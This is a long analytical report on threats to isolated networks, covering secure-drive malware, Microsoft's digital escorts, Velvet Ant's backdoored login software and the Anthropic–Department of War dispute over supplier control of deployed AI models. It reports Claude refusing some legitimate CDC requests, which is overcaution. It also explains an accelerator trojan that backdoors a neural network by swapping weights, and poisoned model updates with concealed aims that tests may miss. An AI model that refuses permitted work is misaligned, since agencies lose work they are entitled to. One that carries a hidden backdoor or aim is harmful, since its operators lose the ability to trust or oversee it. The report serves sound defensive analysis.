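Organisations that have to move data across an air gap often buy USB drives with encryption and password control, and attackers have specifically targeted these drives. In June 2018 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described malware from Tick, a group that mostly spied on organisations in Japan and South Korea. The malware looked for a type of secure drive made by a South Korean defence company. When it found one, it ran a program hidden in a part of the drive that the user could not see. It worked only on Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which were already old but tend to stay in use longer on isolated networks. It also made no attempt to contact the internet, so Unit 42 thought Tick had built it for air-gapped systems.

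Unit 42 did not have an altered drive or a copy of the hidden program. It could not tell whether Tick had compromised the manufacturer's supply chain or altered the drives after they were sold. It saw no sign that the attack was continuing.

In October 2023, the Russian security company Kaspersky described a similar operation, which it named TetrisPhantom. The attackers had spied on government organisations in the Asia-Pacific region through another type of secure drive, one with hardware encryption. They had inserted malicious code into the program on the drive that unlocks it. When someone opened this program on a new computer, the malware also ran, and it could then collect files and spread through other drives of the same type. Kaspersky found few victims, which suggests careful targeting.

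The evidence doesn't establish that the drives in either case were altered at the factory, although some accounts say they were. Malware on an office computer could have altered the unlocking program on a drive that left the factory intact. The result for the user is much the same, because encryption protects the files on a lost drive but doesn't stop a malicious unlocking program. The security label may increase the risk if a guard who would stop an ordinary drive lets through one labeled secure.

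### Bloomberg's disputed server story

The most famous allegation of hardware tampering is still unproved. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, citing 17 anonymous sources, reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to circuit boards for the American server company Supermicro while the boards were being made in China. Bloomberg said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple.

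Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story about malicious hardware on Supermicro boards in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Amazon's and Apple's denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired to examine its boards found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in 2021, with some named sources who described warnings from US officials, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

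Engineers generally agreed that such an implant was possible, so the dispute was about whether anyone had installed one. The lack of a board with the implant counts heavily against the story, since a campaign on that scale should have left many for independent researchers to examine. The story is therefore not good evidence that anyone has tampered with servers in this way.

### AI accelerators and their firmware

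Large AI models run on accelerators, chips that do a learned model's multiplications and additions very quickly. Most are graphics processors or descendants of them. In 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, to put advanced AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which hold secret and more highly restricted information. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon classified AI push expected to drive demand for rugged embedded computing* lists protections that these systems may need, including start-up checks anchored in the hardware, resistance to tampering and assurance about the supply chain.

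An attacker can corrupt a machine-learning system through its accelerator chip without changing the system's files. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the idea of changing a neural network's predictions with a hardware trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in a chip. One of its examples was a medical device altered to make doctors prescribe more of a certain drug. Many early trojan designs assumed that the attacker knew, when the chip was made, which model it would run. Usually nobody knows that, because one company makes the chip and another trains the model later.

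Warnecke, Speith and colleagues found a way round this in *Evil from Within* (2023). They put a trojan into the design of a commercial accelerator from Xilinx. The trojan does nothing until an attacker programs it, which can happen after the chip has been delivered. Their target was a model that recognises traffic signs. An accelerator is too small to hold a whole model, so the weights stream through it during the calculation. The trojan detects the target model and replaces a few of its weights as they pass. In the earlier example of the image sorter, the file would still contain the correct w2, but the chip would multiply x2 by a different number.

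The trojan had to replace only 30 weights, or 0.069 percent of the total. The altered system still read ordinary signs correctly, but it reliably reported a stop sign as a right-of-way sign when the stop sign carried a particular pattern covering 6.25 percent of the image. The trojan made the circuit 0.24 percent larger and did not slow it down. Neither comparing the model file with the original nor scanning its weights for hidden behaviour would reveal the tampering, because the file was unchanged.

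Warnecke and colleagues argue that the attack is within reach of states and large corporations, and they mention military uses in particular. Attackers must alter the chip before or during manufacture, and later obtain a copy of the model, work out the replacement weights and load them into the delivered chip. In a car, a mechanic could load the weights during an inspection. On an air-gapped network, attackers would have to cross the gap a second time, perhaps through a technician or a firmware update. Isolation is therefore a greater obstacle to this attack than to a model that arrives with its backdoor already inside. The obstacle is lower if the network runs a model whose weights anyone can download, because attackers can then prepare the replacement weights in advance.

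The trojan's thirty weights were 0.069 percent of the network, which implies a total of about 43,000 weights, a tiny fraction of what a large language model has. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about small image classifiers, such as those in drones and missile seekers, than about language models. It doesn't show that such a small trojan could control anything as complicated as a written answer.

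An owner may also be able to catch this kind of trojan by running the same images on a chip from another maker and comparing the raw scores. The replaced weights take part in every calculation the model makes, including those on ordinary images, so the scores should differ slightly from a clean chip's even when the final answer is the same. This works only if the second chip is clean and both chips round numbers the same way, which chips from different makers often don't.

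There is no publicly confirmed case of a military accelerator with a malicious circuit or malicious firmware. This is only weak reassurance, because very few people can check. A chip has billions of transistors, and comparing one with its design means taking it apart under a microscope and assuming that nobody tampered with the design. An inventory of components can record which chip is in a server, but the entry will look the same whether or not somebody altered the chip.

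In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors or remote off-switches. The regulator published no technical evidence, so the claim, like Bloomberg's, is best treated as possible but unsupported.

Two other events are better established. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers with AI chips, to find out whether they were being diverted to China. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. A tracker doesn't alter the model, but someone who can open a server in transit to install one could install something else. In early 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and stole a large amount of data, including two certificates for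 signing its software. Other criminals soon used them to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them.

The Lapsus$ theft resembles the first step of the South Korean attack, in which the attackers took certificates from a company whose software the military already trusted. The stolen Nvidia certificates were for Windows software, and there is no sign that the thieves could sign accelerator firmware. A military network that runs AI on such chips still depends on how well the chipmaker guards its signing keys, because administrators will eventually have to carry in an update signed with those keys.

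## Maintenance access and connections that defeat isolation

The administrators who carry updates into an isolated network have more power over it than anyone else who works there. They create accounts, reset passwords, replace failed disks and diagnose server failures, so they must be able to read files, change programs and restart machines almost anywhere on the network. An attacker who can act as an administrator doesn't need a software flaw, and their actions look like routine maintenance. On a network that runs a machine-learning system, the same access is enough to replace the model's weights.

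The usual check on administrators is a log of who did what and when, but someone who controls a machine can often edit its log too. The Pentagon chief information officer's *Cloud Security Playbook Overview* therefore calls for logs that attackers cannot alter "even when they act as system administrators". In practice, this means sending the log to a separate system that those administrators do not run.

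When a complicated product fails, the person who understands the fault often works for the company that made it, so the customer has to give that person access, either on site or over a remote connection. In South Korea, such a connection stayed in place after the work was finished. In the United States, a supplier's engineers worked on military systems for years under supervisors who often could not understand their work.

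### How digital escorts worked

In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems, which ran the department's programs and stored its data in data centres managed by Microsoft. These systems held unclassified information and were not air-gapped.

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by Impact Level. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) assigns controlled unclassified information to Levels 4 and 5, and Level 5 also covers unclassified national security systems. According to ProPublica, the engineers in China helped maintain systems at Levels 4 and 5, which include material that directly supports military operations. DISA acknowledged escorts only "in select unclassified environments". There is no public evidence that the arrangement extended to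 the secret systems at Level 6.

The arrangement arose because the Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents, while many of the Microsoft engineers who understood the cloud were in China, India and Europe. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with federal officials, told ProPublica that the department had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to maintain its cloud directly. Crowley thought the extra labour would make the cloud too expensive for the government. Supervising the foreign engineers remotely was "the path of least resistance", and Microsoft began doing it around 2016.

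A typical job went like this:

1. A Microsoft cloud product needed support, and an engineer in China filed an online ticket to take on the work.
2. A "digital escort", a US citizen with a security clearance, picked up the ticket.
3. The two met on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, installing a bug fix or reading logs to trace a fault.
4. The engineer sent the escort the necessary commands.
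5. The escort copied them and pasted them into the government's cloud.

The engineer had no direct access to the system, so the arrangement arguably met the wording of the rule. But the escort who entered the commands often could not judge whether they were safe. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," a current escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not know if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.

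The escort worked for Insight Global, one of at least two staffing companies involved. Its team of roughly 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers and developers in China. In January 2025 the company advertised for another escort, with pay starting at 18 dollars an hour. The main requirement was a secret-level clearance, and some technical skills were listed as "nice to have". Many escorts had come from the armed forces, where they had obtained their clearances. Nobody has published figures for the programme as a whole.

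NIST had long recommended escorts for repairs inside restricted offices, where someone who is cleared and also "technically qualified" watches a technician who has no clearance. An escort in a server room can at least see the technician open the wrong cabinet, but over a video call there is little to watch except the commands. Technical qualification therefore matters more for remote escorts, and Microsoft's escorts often lacked it.

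Erickson said the escorts were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords, customer data and personal information. They may have protected confidentiality reasonably well, since noticing a list of names on the screen takes little training. Escorts do much less to protect a system's integrity, because recognising a command that secretly changes the system takes about as much skill as writing it.

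### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft said that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems" and that its escorts had the right clearances and training. As further safeguards, it described automated code reviews and an internal process called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States checks requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the idea of using escorts, added that audit logs could alert Microsoft or the government to trouble, and called the remaining risk "minimal". Erickson thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

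These safeguards would probably have stopped a clumsy attack, but it is hard to say more because Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox works. Erickson said that an escort provides "a recording and a witness" but does not prevent bad acts. The working escort was confident that someone would catch a malicious update, but had no idea whether they would catch it before it did damage.

Crowley made a different argument that is harder to dismiss. While negotiating with the government, Crowley asked a federal official whether only US citizens had written the code in products from other suppliers, such as IBM. The official couldn't say for certain. Crowley reasoned that if the government already ran software that foreigners might have written, it had no grounds to treat the cloud differently.

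A command pasted into a live system takes effect at once, on that system alone, whereas a finished product is normally tested before release and the same copy goes to many customers, one of whom may notice something wrong. But Crowley was right that the citizenship rule covered only part of the exposure. An engineer barred from sending commands to the Pentagon's cloud might still write part of the next update, and the rule for people handling sensitive data would not obviously apply to that work.

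### What the Pentagon was told

Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the escorts and that the government had approved them. ProPublica later obtained the security plan Microsoft submitted on 28 February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, several paragraphs headed "Escorted Access" stated that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel" who asked for access. The plan did not mention China or foreign engineers, or disclose that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. DISA reviewed and accepted the plan.

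Microsoft therefore disclosed that it used escorts, but it did not say who the unscreened people were, a fact that would have alarmed the reader. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, had never heard of the practice and called it a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". A reviewer could have asked who the unscreened people were, but on the available evidence nobody did.

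The outside check was also weak. The government relies on assessment companies that the cloud provider hires and pays. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to its assessor, Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee described the system as paying for the outcome you want, but Kratos vehemently denied this. In *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*, Dudley and Burke (2026) found a related failure in the civilian approval programme. Reviewers complained in 2024 that another big Microsoft cloud product lacked "proper detailed security documentation", and the programme authorised it anyway.

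The Pentagon had received at least one direct warning. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, contacted a Defense Department hotline about the escorts. DISA's inspector general interviewed Schiller and three others, closed the case that August and referred it to management. When ProPublica asked about escorts a year later, a DISA spokesman consulted more than three dozen colleagues and reported that "literally no one seems to know anything about this". Schiller's description of how the escorts worked was accurate, but he was easy to discount because he had also claimed that Microsoft was collaborating with the Chinese Communist Party, a claim for which ProPublica found no proof.

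### The new rules

On 18 July 2025, three days after the first article on the practice, Microsoft announced that engineering teams in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud. According to ProPublica, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote the same day that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems". A Pentagon memo of that date ordered officials to make sure that new information technology was secure against supply-chain attack and to review cloud providers' programmes for detecting insider threats, according to GovWin's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*.

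In August Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit of the escort programme, and an investigation into whether the engineers in China had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about". But the department had already qualified the word "never", telling ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers "may be deemed an acceptable risk", depending partly on the country they came from.

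The September 2025 contract rules took that softer approach. The revised requirements, as quoted by ProPublica, allow only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's cloud systems. Their escorts "must be technically qualified" in the system or code concerned. Providers must also keep logs that identify the escort and the person escorted, with country of origin, and record the commands executed and the settings changed.

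The requirement for qualified escorts addresses the main weakness, though it may be expensive to meet. Insight Global's escort said the jobs varied too widely for anyone to get the necessary training. An escort who could judge all of them would be close to doing the engineer's work, and Microsoft had adopted escorts to avoid paying for that. The logs are cheaper and will help an investigator after an attack, but they won't stop a harmful command from running.

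Congress then put the ban into law. Dudley and Burke (2025) reported in December, in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, that President Trump had signed a defence act barring anyone based in China and other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems. The other countries are Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the ban covers both direct and indirect access, according to the full article as republished by The Fulcrum. According to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), supervision by a US citizen escort no longer makes such access permissible.

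Accounts of the law differ on whom it excludes. GovWin says it bars citizens of the listed countries, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain nations. A Chinese citizen working in Seattle would be barred under GovWin's version but not Nextgov's. Under both versions, engineers in India or Europe may continue to work under escort.

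Nobody has publicly shown that anyone used the escorts to attack the Pentagon. The law required Hegseth to brief congressional committees on the changes by 1 June 2026. In July 2026 ProPublica reported that the Pentagon would not comment on whether its investigation had found anything. This silence is weak evidence either way. Investigators would have to review about a decade of pasted commands, and the older records may lack the details that the September rules require.

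An isolated network is still exposed to commands typed by the people inside it. If the escort had worked in an air-gapped room, typing commands that an engineer had sent on paper, the gap would have kept the engineer from seeing the results, but the commands would still have run. The vendor engineers who service AI models on classified networks raise a similar problem.

### Operation Highland

In June 2026 the security company Sygnia described attackers who had taken over the administrators' means of logging in on a network with no direct internet connection. Sygnia called the case Operation Highland and attributed it to Velvet Ant, a spying group that it links to China. Sygnia did not name the victim, but *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026) describes it as a provider of critical national infrastructure. There is no indication that the network was military.

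The attackers began with internet-facing servers. How they got into them is unknown, according to Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years*. They disguised their tools as ordinary system processes and set them to run again after every restart. They then reconfigured a web server to pass their requests to a second server deeper inside the organisation. A program on the second server opened remote login sessions on machines in the isolated segment. The attackers could then use web requests to run commands on machines that had no internet access, because each computer in the chain could reach the next.

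The intermediate servers gave the attackers a way into an isolated network, as the embassy clerk's USB drive had, but without the delay, and they also carried stolen data out. *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the attackers obtained sensitive data this way even though the segment had no direct link to the internet.

To keep its access, Velvet Ant altered the login software on the victim's Linux servers. It replaced PAM, the component that checks passwords, and OpenSSH, a set of programs that handles remote logins, with versions that worked normally for everyone else. Investigators found nine variants of the main password-checking module. Some admitted anyone who had a secret password, and others also recorded staff usernames and passwords. The altered OpenSSH programs captured more passwords and recorded the commands administrators typed.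 The attackers also added their own digital keys to the servers' lists of accepted keys, which gave them a third way in.

Changing every password would therefore have achieved little, because the altered programs would have recorded the new ones and the attackers' keys would still have worked. The Hacker News (2026) advises defenders to remove the altered software before changing the passwords.

Investigators dated the break-in with the help of password and command logs kept by one of the attackers' older OpenSSH variants, which showed activity as early as 2016. The claim that the attackers were inside for nearly ten years depends on such traces, which are good evidence that they had arrived by 2016 but weaker evidence of how active they were in the years between. All the public accounts also rely on Sygnia, which sells this kind of investigation, and nobody else can easily check them because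 the victim has not been named.

The intrusion lasted partly because security products mostly detect known malicious programs or suspicious events. Here the programs had familiar names, were in their usual places and produced no unusual log entries. Velvet Ant also seems to choose equipment that defenders rarely inspect. Sygnia had found the group in 2024 on devices that distribute network traffic, and later that year on network switches.

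The segment's isolation also made the clean-up harder. Most of its machines could not reach the internet to download a clean copy of the login software, and they ran several versions of Linux, so somebody had to bring in a matching replacement for each one. A wrong replacement could have locked the administrators out of a system that was running critical infrastructure. Sygnia rehearsed the repair on a laboratory copy, recorded the details of each machine beforehand and tested the login software straight after replacing it.

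Less capable attackers could probably use the technique too. Xavier Mertens, an instructor at the security training organisation SANS Institute, told Muncaster that groups who hijack Linux machines to mine cryptocurrency have long used altered copies of OpenSSH. Building the path into the segment and staying unnoticed for years would have taken more skill.

### Networks called air-gapped that are not

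Muncaster repeatedly calls the Highland network "air-gapped", but the same article traces the attackers' route through connected servers. The network can't have been air-gapped, since the attackers logged in remotely. It was segmented, meaning that only configuration separated it from its owners' other systems. Mitchell's phrase "no direct internet connectivity" is accurate but easy to misread as "no connectivity".

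The Informationsverbund Berlin-Bonn, which links Germany's chancellery, parliament, Foreign Office and other departments, has also been called air-gapped. In February 2018 it became known that intruders had got into it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of an air-gapped German government network*, an entry in its list of state-sponsored cyber operations, describes the network as "air gapped from the global internet" and names Russia as the suspected sponsor. But later that year ESET analysed malware linked to the breach of the Foreign Office and found that the attackers controlled it with e-mail attachments. A computer that can receive e-mail from the internet is not air-gapped, even if a gateway filters the mail. People may have used the term only to mean that the network was better protected than an ordinary office network.

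In both cases outside writers applied the "air-gapped" label, and there is no record of what the owners believed. The South Korean military, by contrast, had itself vouched for its network's separation. Two or three cases are too few to show how common the mistake is. It can be expected among reported breaches of "air-gapped" networks, though, because a network separated only by its settings is easier to enter than one with a real air gap.

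This loose usage makes air gaps look weaker than they are, since intruders who came through a chain of servers did not cross one. It also makes segmented networks look safer to the people who run them. Sygnia warned, in the report quoted by Help Net Security, that an "assumption of isolation can create a false sense of security". An organisation that believes nobody can reach its servers has little reason to check whether their login software is genuine.

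### What to check before calling a network isolated

Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, told Muncaster that the question is whether an attacker could eventually reach a system by any path, and that a direct internet connection is only one such path. Defenders tend to work from diagrams of the network they intended to build. The Highland segment would have passed inspection if inspectors had checked only whether its machines could open a web page.

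An organisation that wants to call a network isolated should therefore be able to answer several questions from inspection:

- **What is physically connected?** Someone has to trace the cables, wireless devices and shared equipment, including anything a contractor installed for a temporary job. The check has to follow every maintenance visit, because a network that was isolated last month may have a new cable.
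- **What can reach the machines that can reach the network?** For each computer with a connection into the network, the inspector asks what can connect to that computer, and continues outward until the chain ends or arrives at the internet. Highland took at least two such steps.
- **Who can log in, and from where?** The list should include suppliers' staff, the people who supervise them and any automated accounts. If the same passwords or account servers also serve a less trusted network, an intruder there may be able to log in as an administrator here.
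- **Is the login software genuine?** Administrators should compare it with clean copies from outside the network, using tools that do not depend on the machine under inspection. An altered system may give false answers about itself, as Stuxnet's display did at Natanz.
- **Who can change the logs?** At least one copy should be beyond the reach of the administrators whose work it records.

Testers should also try to get in from outside and to send data out from inside. If either attempt succeeds, the network is not isolated. Failed attempts are weaker evidence that it is isolated, because the testers may have missed a path that a patient attacker would find, or a connection may exist only while a contractor is at work.

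If the inspection finds that only settings separate the network from the outside world, the network is "segmented", and its owners should watch it as closely as any connected network. If the inspection finds no electronic path, the network is air-gapped, and its owners still need to check everything that people carry across the gap. They also need to keep tested, offline copies of their systems because they cannot download clean ones in an emergency.

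## How AI models reach classified networks and what their suppliers control afterwards

In 2025, couriers took OpenAI's o3, a commercial AI model, to Venado, a supercomputer on a classified US network. Venado is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons for the Department of Energy. The model's weights arrived in locked briefcases under armed guard, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026).

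On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, and that the machine had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". The move, the delivery and the announcement were separate events, so accounts that give different dates for the deployment need not contradict each other. In Venado's first year, researchers used it to study subjects such as materials, disease treatment and the power grid. Its new uses include research on how plutonium ages, and researchers at the Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories share the machine.

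The guards protected the weights from theft, which mattered because anyone who copies the file has the model, and they made it hard to swap the file in transit. They could not prevent changes made before OpenAI locked the briefcases. The attackers in South Korea had started inside the supplier, so sending antivirus updates by armed courier would not have stopped a tampered one.

### What arrives with the weights

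At Los Alamos, Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the supercomputer, Nvidia made its chips and OpenAI trained the model. A working installation usually also needs most of the following, and somebody has to carry each part in or build it on site:

- The runtime, which often consists of many smaller packages by different programmers.
- Drivers and firmware, which let the runtime use the accelerator chips.
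- Templates, which wrap each question in standard markers and standing instructions before the model reads it. A changed template can change every answer although the weights stay the same.
- Adapters, small extra sets of weights that adjust a model for a particular job.
- Tuning data, the examples that the supplier or customer uses to train the model further for that job.
- Filters and monitors, which score or block what goes into the model and what comes out.
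- Connected tools, such as a document search or a mapping program, which determine what the model can look up and what it can do.
- Later versions of all of these.

A buyer who has verified a model's weights has checked only one of the system's many parts. The file that holds the weights may also carry malicious code, which is a separate danger from anything the model has learned. The legal dispute over Anthropic's Claude models was mostly about the weights and who can change them. Control over the other parts differs because different companies make them and the customer's own administrators can alter several of them.

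### Claude and its replacements

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The department got Claude through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, and through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic delivered the model, and the contractors built it into products the department used.

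From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic trained them to work with classified material, which its commercial models may refuse to handle. The department granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. When Anthropic sued the department in March 2026, it described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the department's classified systems.

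By then the two sides had fallen out. The department then reached agreements with eight companies for Impact Levels 6 and 7 in May 2026. Vincent reported that under secretary Emil Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude. Maven, the Palantir system that many military users rely on, had switched months earlier, and its users now had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

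On 5 March the department gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. When Michael spoke on 10 September, about a tenth of the work still had to be moved. A court had blocked one of the two designations in the meantime, so technical difficulty may not account for all of the delay. Still, replacing a model that other companies had built into their products took more than six months.

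### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department began in autumn 2025, over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account. The department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

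Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Hegseth saw the issue as one of command. In his view, an elected government decides which lawful operations to carry out, and a supplier that reserves the right to forbid some of them is claiming a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued more narrowly that a commander cannot build plans around a critical tool if its vendor keeps control over lawful uses of it.

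On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to keep and too important to lose. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but the government later conceded that this order had no legal basis.

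Michael set out the security case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would have "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The day after Hegseth formally adopted this reasoning, Michael sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

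Michael's fear combines three different powers a supplier might have. The supplier might be able to reach a copy of the model that is already running, might change the model by sending a new version, or might have shaped the model's behaviour in training, before the customer received it.

### Reaching a running copy

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, quotes sworn declarations that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" for a model inside a secure government system. Anthropic's staff cannot log in to change or stop the model, push changes to it unannounced, or see what users ask. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene.

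These declarations come from an interested party, but Lin found that the government and its contractors, who run the systems and were well placed to contradict the declarations, had offered nothing that did so. The claim is also plausible because the networks are isolated. Without a connection, Anthropic could not send a shutdown signal and would have needed a trigger built in beforehand.

In a later declaration, Michael listed ways in which Anthropic could still affect a delivered model. The government's best answer was that Anthropic engineers with security clearances might work on it. Anthropic replied that only the department could give these engineers access, and that they would work under its supervision and at its direction. This is reassuring only if the supervisor understands the work, which Microsoft's digital escorts often did not. Still, the department has to authorise each visit,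 so it knows about the visit in advance and can refuse it.

Michael's memorandum also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. A deployed model does not learn from use unless someone sets it up to do so, and Anthropic's declarations describe its deployed models as static. A static model can become outdated as the world changes, and a new template or tool can change its answers, but neither gives its maker access to it.

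Later in the case, the government wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". Based on the public evidence, it was right to drop that argument, because a properly maintained air gap gives the customer control of the running copy of the model.

### Sending a new version

The government's lawyers switched to arguing that Anthropic might deliver an updated model it had subverted or "poisoned". On 17 March Michael had sworn that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. Lin took such changes as a sign that officials were looking for reasons to support a decision they had already made.

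That may be a fair reading of the officials' motives, but the second argument is much better than the first. It does not depend on a secret connection, because the customer carries the new version into the network.

A new version of a model is also harder to check than an ordinary software update, where a reviewer can read the few lines that changed. According to the declarations, Anthropic trains a new Claude model to completely replace the existing one rather than altering it. Nearly all the weights may differ, so there is no short list of changes to read.

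Anthropic answers that the customer decides whether to install the new version. Cloud providers and the department test each model before approving it, comparing its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. If the department distrusts a new version, it can keep using the old one. Neither Michael's memorandum nor anything else in the official record explained why this testing would fail to catch a harmful change.

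This gives some protection, but less than it seems to. Tests cover only a sample of a model's behaviour, and training can instil a concealed aim that ordinary tests may not reveal. A department that wants the best model available will also keep accepting new ones, and each gives the supplier another chance to change what runs inside the network. Michael told reporters in September that the leading model changes "every month", and maybe every week.

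Lin pointed out that this danger is not unique to Anthropic, since many other defence suppliers could also try to hide something harmful in an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, but it considered Anthropic different because it did not trust the company.

The government had trouble explaining how that distrust related to the contract. In March it told the California court that it would not have acted if Anthropic had accepted the disputed term. It later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, Anthropic's acceptance of the term would not have removed the risk. Anthropic argued in its brief that a company that wanted to sabotage the military would have signed, kept quiet and stayed in the supply chain.

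A supplier could build its convictions into a product without intending sabotage. A company that has told its customer that certain uses are wrong might make its next model less likely to assist with them, and might regard this as responsible engineering. The customer would therefore have a reason to worry even if everyone at the company were honest. This argument is plausible, though the official record contains no evidence that Anthropic planned to do anything like this to a model for the department.

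### Choices made in training

Every company that trains a model has the third power, and Anthropic uses it openly. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's decision on the designation, describes how the company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a "constitution" of broader principles, which include weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

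Such training works just as well behind an air gap, because a model trained to refuse a request can do so without further instruction from its maker. A court could therefore accept all of Anthropic's sworn evidence about kill switches and still conclude that the company influences what its model does on an isolated network. Anthropic says that, as a practical matter, it can influence the department's use of its models "only prior to operational deployment", which is also when a supplier has the most influence.

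The two restrictions in dispute were contractual terms in a usage policy. Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce the policy or directly see how the department used Claude. Unlike a refusal learned in training, the terms could not have stopped Claude in mid-operation.

An incident in the court papers shows how easily people confuse contract terms with trained behaviour. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and the government's lawyers cited these refusals repeatedly. The CDC was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The refusals are good evidence that trained restrictions can obstruct legitimate government work, but weaker evidence about military models with different training.

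In the other incident, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software contractor. The appeals court described a dispute over whether the contract barred that use, which left the department unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". Lin, who appears to be describing the same episode, noted that the record did not show what the executive's concern was, that nobody had identified any step to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection.

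Such a conversation might reasonably unsettle a commander. Michael also swore that Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. Nobody wants to negotiate by telephone during an attack, but if an officer had gone ahead without calling, Claude would have behaved exactly as before. The department would have risked breaching its contract and losing future versions, which is serious for a customer, but it would not have lost the model during the battle.

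At the hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges focused more on the model than on the contract. Judge Gregory Katsas said it "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They were right, but this is a weak argument against one company, because the models that replaced Claude are also black boxes and their makers also trained them to refuse some requests.

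If a supplier openly trains restrictions into a model, the department can ask for a version without them, as national security customers in effect did with Claude Gov. It can also test the model on the tasks it cares about before relying on it. A change that the supplier conceals, or that an attacker makes without the supplier's knowledge, is harder to deal with. The litigation produced no evidence of either in Claude.

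### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two statutes, which define "supply chain risk" in slightly different words. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal supply-chain law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
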